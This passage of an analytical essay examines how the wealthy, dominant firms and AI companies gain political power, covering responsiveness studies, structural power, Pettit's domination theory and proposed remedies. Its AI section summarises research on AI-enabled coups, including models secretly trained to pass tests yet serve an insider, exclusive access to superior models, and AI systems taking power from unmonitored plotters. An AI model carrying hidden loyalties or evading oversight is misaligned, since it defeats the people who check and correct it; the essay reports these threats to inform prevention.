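The affluent like A and B more than the poor do, and the poor like C and D more. Within each pair, the proposal with more support among the poor has a better chance. But when an analyst combines all four, support among the poor seems not to matter. The average chance is 30 per cent whether 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the poor support a proposal. The average chance still rises with support among the affluent, from 20 to 30 to 40 per cent.

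The analyst might be right that only the affluent matter. Officials could produce these four rows by ignoring the poor completely, or by listening to both groups equally but passing A and B more readily for some unrelated reason. Enns accepts that Gilens's data cannot settle which group has more influence, but he finds that policy follows the preferences of the public as a whole, even after accounting for the positions of business and other interest groups.

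In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) asked Enns whether the political conclusion had really changed, since proposals still pass more often when the affluent like them more than other people do. Enns replied that officials lack such detailed figures on each group's opinions, so something else must explain the pattern.

Neither side has measured the influence of billionaires. A family at the 90th income percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the combined income of two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. Gilens and Page suspect that much of the influence they found belongs to a tiny group of the very rich, but they cannot show this with their surveys.

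Research on other countries also suggests that policy tilts slightly towards the rich. *Economic inequality and political responsiveness*, a review of 25 studies, found that outcomes generally fit the preferences of the rich better, though the results varied widely. *No, capitalist liberal democracies* cites a study of 30 European countries in which policy matched the wishes of low-income citizens 53.7 per cent of the time and those of high-income citizens 57.1 per cent of the time.

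All these studies leave out proposals that pollsters never asked about. One reader of Gelman's blog suggested that the richest 1 per cent disagree about most things, but no idea gets onto the agenda unless some of them back it. If so, public arguments would look like fair contests between rich factions, and the surveys would show little inequality. The surveys would also leave out any bills that Fairshake's threats discouraged.

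### Firms a government cannot do without

Structural power is influence that comes from controlling what a government needs, and it doesn't require lobbying. The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private owners decide where to build and how many people to hire, but voters blame the government when jobs disappear. *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power* (2016) summarises his conclusion that politicians therefore have to pay attention to business, whether or not it gives them money.

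Lindblom was arguing against colleagues who treated business as one interest group among many, like unions and churches, as a review in The New York Review of Books explains. A church and a company can both protest a new tax, but the company can also cancel a factory, and it may do so because it expects a lower profit, not to punish anyone. Governor Newsom feared that California's billionaires would leave, and that fear would have given him a reason to oppose Proposition 40 even if none of them had spent money against it.

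Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies Lindblom's theory to Tesla's factory in the German state of Brandenburg. The state let Tesla start building before granting a final environmental permit. When Tesla wanted to expand in 2024, about 65 per cent of local voters opposed the plan in a non-binding poll. The council approved a smaller version three months later, so the voters had some effect, but the town still let its largest employer expand.

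The theory has trouble explaining why business so often loses, as the technology investors did on tariffs and skilled-worker visas. Culpepper (2017), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, says earlier scholars struggled to solve this problem. According to *The Structural Power of Business*, critics such as David Vogel thought the theory left too little room for choice, and later versions also consider the people involved and their ideas about how an economy should work. Markets also restrain some governments more than others. *The Third Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that bond markets and capital flight limit Western politicians, while Xi Jinping has at least partly subdued such forces in China.

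A government may also depend on one firm's product. The political scientist Cornelia Woll argues in American Affairs that such dependence can bias public decisions even if the firm never lobbies. An official who knows that only one company can do a job will hesitate to fine it or cancel its contract.

Rocket launches show how the government and a private supplier can depend on each other. When Trump threatened Musk's government contracts in June 2025, Musk posted that SpaceX would begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft, the only American craft then regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. Retiring Dragon would have left NASA without a regular American craft for those flights, but SpaceX would also have lost a major customer. In April 2025 the Space Force had already tried to limit its dependence on SpaceX by dividing about 54 planned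 launches among SpaceX (28), United Launch Alliance (19) and Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin (7).

In 2022, the Pentagon split a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. But moving data from one supplier to another can still be slow and expensive, so an agency may in practice depend on just one of them. Palantir's agreement with the Army raises the same problem.

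Dependence on AI companies is newer. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) argues that as hospitals, banks and public offices adopt AI, the firms behind the main models take over some of the work of governing. It also says these firms and populist politicians distrust regulators and courts for different reasons, which would make their interests parallel. Littlejohn, in *The Rise of Techno-feudalism*, writes that the US government now needs Anthropic more than Anthropic needs the government. He thinks the company is conscientious but is not very reassured by that. He may overstate its leverage, because OpenAI and Google also sell strong models, and a government can regulate or even take over a company in its territory.

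The British East India Company is the usual historical comparison. It governed an empire for its shareholders, according to a ThePrint column on AI companies. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the British state disbanded the company's navy, took over its army and nationalised its possessions. The historian William Dalrymple sees this as proof that states can control corporations, according to Common Dreams. States can do so, but the company had already ruled much of India for about a century before Britain took over.

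### Power that nobody uses

Structural power matters because it changes what governments do. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that power can wrong people even if it changes nothing. He belongs to the republican tradition (unrelated to the US party), which defines freedom as not living under anyone's unchecked power. Under Pettit's definition, as set out in Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025), one person dominates another if he can interfere in some of the other's choices whenever he likes and without having to answer for it.

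Pettit's main example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. Pettit says that the slave is not free, because everything he does is with the master's permission. He would count as free, for as long as the kindness lasts, on the ordinary view of freedom as the absence of obstacles. A wife who constantly praises a bad-tempered husband to keep him calm is in a similar position to the slave's. Both lack "antipower", Pettit's word for some means of holding the stronger person to account.

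Musk's satellite network, Starlink, is a modern example. Ukraine's army relied on it after the Russian invasion of 2022. Musk wrote in 2023 that he had refused an emergency request to switch it on as far as Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, because SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He also said that US sanctions barred the service there without government approval. His decision may have been wise, but a republican would object that Ukrainians depended on a foreign businessman whom they could not overrule or remove. That would also have been true if he had agreed to the request.

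Small companies can be subject to private power too. Lynn (2019), in *Killing the competition*, writes that American entrepreneurs used to fear losing a sale and now fear "the arbitrary edict" of giant corporations. A seller who depends on one online marketplace may avoid criticising it even without being threatened. The writers who, by one member's account, deferred to billionaires in the group chats were in a similar position.

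Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer both argued in 2008 that the ordinary view of freedom can explain these cases. They say the slave is less free because he cannot both do as he likes and be rude to his master, who would probably punish him for the rudeness. If the master would never punish him, they think he has lost no freedom. On their view, we should ask how likely an investor is to use his power, so his character and aims matter a good deal.

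Pettit's standard may also be impossible to meet. Thomas Simpson (2017) pointed out that enough ordinary citizens could always band together and oppress a minority without fear of punishment, so by that standard everyone would be unfree. In reply, republican theorists usually say that people who have not organised do not yet form a group that can dominate anyone. If that is right, coordination matters again, because nine investors who can act together have a kind of power they would lack if they constantly quarrelled.

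Hamilton applies the theory to the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Their owners can influence an election in a country where they do not live and whose government may be unable to hold them to account. He also discusses a contrary argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who think government by algorithm could reduce domination because a program has no will of its own and leaves less to the moods and prejudices of officials. They add that citizens must be able to challenge the program's decisions, so that it doesn't just carry out its makers' wishes.

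### How advanced AI could raise the stakes

Until now, even dictators have needed the cooperation of many people. In August 1991, the leaders of the Soviet coup wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament, but the unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this check on power, and describe three ways it might.

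In the simplest case, if AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could replace people who might refuse an illegal order. He would not have to replace all of them, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize a capital.

AI systems might also have secret loyalties. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to behave normally in every test but serve his interests at a critical moment. If that model helped build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on to them. A government that bought these models for its army would not know whom they would obey.

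The third danger is exclusive access. AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them. If one company's model became far better than any other at hacking, strategy or weapons design, the few people who controlled it could have the equivalent of a huge expert staff that nobody else could hire or question.

The most likely plotters include heads of state as well as company executives, since a president already commands an army. Musk is an obvious person to ask about because he controls an AI developer, a satellite network and a social media platform, but having the means is not evidence that he intends to plot anything. Littlejohn took part in RAND's war game *The Day After AGI*. One lesson he drew was that a rogue private company with such technology might be almost as dangerous to the United States as China would be.

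A coup of this kind would require AI that can replace soldiers as well as analysts, and no army is close to running without people. The plotters would also have to stay ahead of rival companies and their own government's security services, and they would have to trust their AI systems. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that anyone who tried this would make it easy for the AI systems to take power, because the plotters could not easily use people to monitor the systems. This risk should deter careful plotters, but it also increases the harm that reckless ones could do.

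AI could also weaken democracy without a coup. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists power concentration, a shift of control to a few people whom others can no longer check or remove, among the harms that no single actor has to intend. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this might happen. People influence their governments deliberately by voting, but also without trying, because a state needs them to work, pay taxes and serve in its army, and would ruin itself by ruining them. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century.

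If AI did most of the work, a state could live on taxes from AI companies and would have much less reason to educate its citizens, keep them healthy or listen to them. Some governments that live on oil revenue are already in this position. Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in one area to speed up changes in another. For example, companies that save money by replacing workers could spend more on politics to win rules that let them replace more. This could happen without anyone wanting power, and a company that refused to take part might lose out to one that did take part.

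Pensioners' influence is hard for this theory to explain. They do little paid work and no fighting, but politicians are careful not to offend them because they vote. If voting alone is enough to protect people, they need not lose their influence as AI spreads. The theory's supporters could answer that pensioners live among workers and soldiers whom the state needs and who expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet tried to sustain a democracy while needing almost nobody's labour, so there is no evidence to show which side is right.

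Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that dependence on AI could gradually weaken human control, but they object to treating each step as proof of the next. Handing a task to a machine does not disempower anyone who can still overrule it, replace it or change the arrangement. They think anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must also explain how people would lose every means of reversing it. This suggests watching for more specific signs than the spread of AI, such as a public office with no staff left who can do the work without it.

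### The case for private political power

Defenders of private political power can point out that the rich disagree with one another. Musk and Reid Hoffman funded opposing sides in Texas, and Public First outspent Leading the Future in Manhattan. James Madison hoped for something like this in 1787, when he argued that a large republic would contain too many factions for any one to rule. Spending limits might also help incumbents, because challengers need money to become known.

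Voters can also reject well-funded candidates. Gelman cites the 2025 New York mayoral election, in which heavy spending by billionaires failed to elect Andrew Cuomo. Michael Bloomberg alone gave more than $8 million to a super PAC supporting Cuomo in the Democratic primary. Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist who wanted to tax the rich, beat Cuomo in the primary and again in November. The 2026 midterms were a similar but more expensive defeat for big donors. The Heritage Foundation (2017) concluded that the data mostly do not support the claim that inequality threatens democracy, and later criticism of Gilens and Page has made that view easier to defend.

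Private wealth can also protect people from the state. The economist Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that dissenters need funding from outside the government. Without it, they would depend on the government for their wages. He observed that rich individuals had often financed radical movements, as Friedrich Engels did by supporting Karl Marx. More recently, private companies brought some of the cases that ended Trump's emergency tariffs, and foundations fund many of the groups that sue administrations of both parties.

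Attempts to restrain private power can backfire. The libertarian philosopher Roderick Long, in *Invisible Hands and Incantations*, argues that regulation often favours large established firms, which can afford to comply when small ones cannot. This is close to David Sacks's complaint about Anthropic. But Long is also critical of big business, and says deregulation often helps it too, by freeing companies that still receive public subsidies and privileges. If the government took control of the strongest AI models to keep them from a few executives, they would be under the control of a president, whom Davidson and his colleagues consider at least as plausible a plotter.

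This defence is stronger on some subjects than on others. Billionaires check one another on which party should govern and how to regulate AI. They have much less reason to do so on taxes that all of them would pay, as the one-sided fundraising over Proposition 40 suggests. Voters can reject a candidate at the next election, but they cannot vote on who launches satellites or sees an unreleased AI model. And a rich man who protects dissenters can stop whenhe chooses, so a republican would say they are still subject to his power, as they would be under a kindly master.

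### What could reduce each danger

Limits on donations would address unequal influence over elections and access to politicians, but not the government's dependence on a company it cannot replace. In the United States, the Supreme Court's rulings on campaign money also restrict such limits. In 2024 about three-quarters of voters in Maine supported a $5,000 cap on gifts to super PACs, and a federal judge blocked it the following year. Public funding avoids that obstacle because it adds money for other candidates instead of limiting donations. New York gives city candidates who join its programme $8 for every dollar of small donations from residents, and Mamdani used it.

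Disclosure helps most against secrecy. If nonprofit groups had to name their large donors, reporters could tell more easily who was coordinating with whom, and voters could judge an advertisement by who paid for it. Disclosure would not make anyone less powerful, and it would not reveal threats that worked without any payment.

Taxes on wealth target the source of several kinds of power at once, but the rates under discussion are too low to reduce that power much. After a one-time 5 per cent tax, someone with $1 trillion would still have $950 billion, enough to pay for Musk's 2026 election spending well over a thousand times. An annual tax would shrink a fortune only if its rate exceeded the owner's investment returns. Such taxes can still raise money for public services, which is the main reason California's healthcare union wanted one. Structural power is an obstacle here too, though the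 richest people would find a national tax harder to escape than a state one.

Antitrust law can reduce structural power and domination by giving customers and suppliers alternatives. Lynn blames the present fear among entrepreneurs on the weakening of these laws a generation ago. Davis (2022), in *Taming Corporate Power in the 21st Century*, thinks breaking up large companies is outdated because information technology has changed how the economy works. A government may be able to reduce its own dependence more quickly by buying from several suppliers. This costs more in the short run, and the Space Force could have launched more satellites by using only the cheapest company, but it gives officials a credible way to refuse a supplier's demands. Officials could also insist on owning their data in a form that a competitor's software can read.

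To prevent AI-enabled coups, Davidson and his colleagues want AI companies to forbid their models from helping anyone seize power, and to let independent experts check the models for secret loyalties. They also want military systems to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. To prevent exclusive access, companies would share their strongest capabilities with several bodies that can watch one another, including parts of the government that the president does not control. But this conflicts with the aim of keeping models from being misused or stolen, because that risk grows with each additional group that has access to a model that can find weaknesses in computer systems.

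Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose a partial remedy, which is for journalists, researchers and artists to negotiate as groups over the use of their work in AI. They doubt that regulation alone would be enough, given the political influence of AI companies, or that freely available models would spread power widely if the best ones stayed private or only the rich could afford to run them. Their proposal would give people bargaining power only while AI companies needed new human work. If that need ended, people would have to rely on their votes and on whatever rights they had already written into law.
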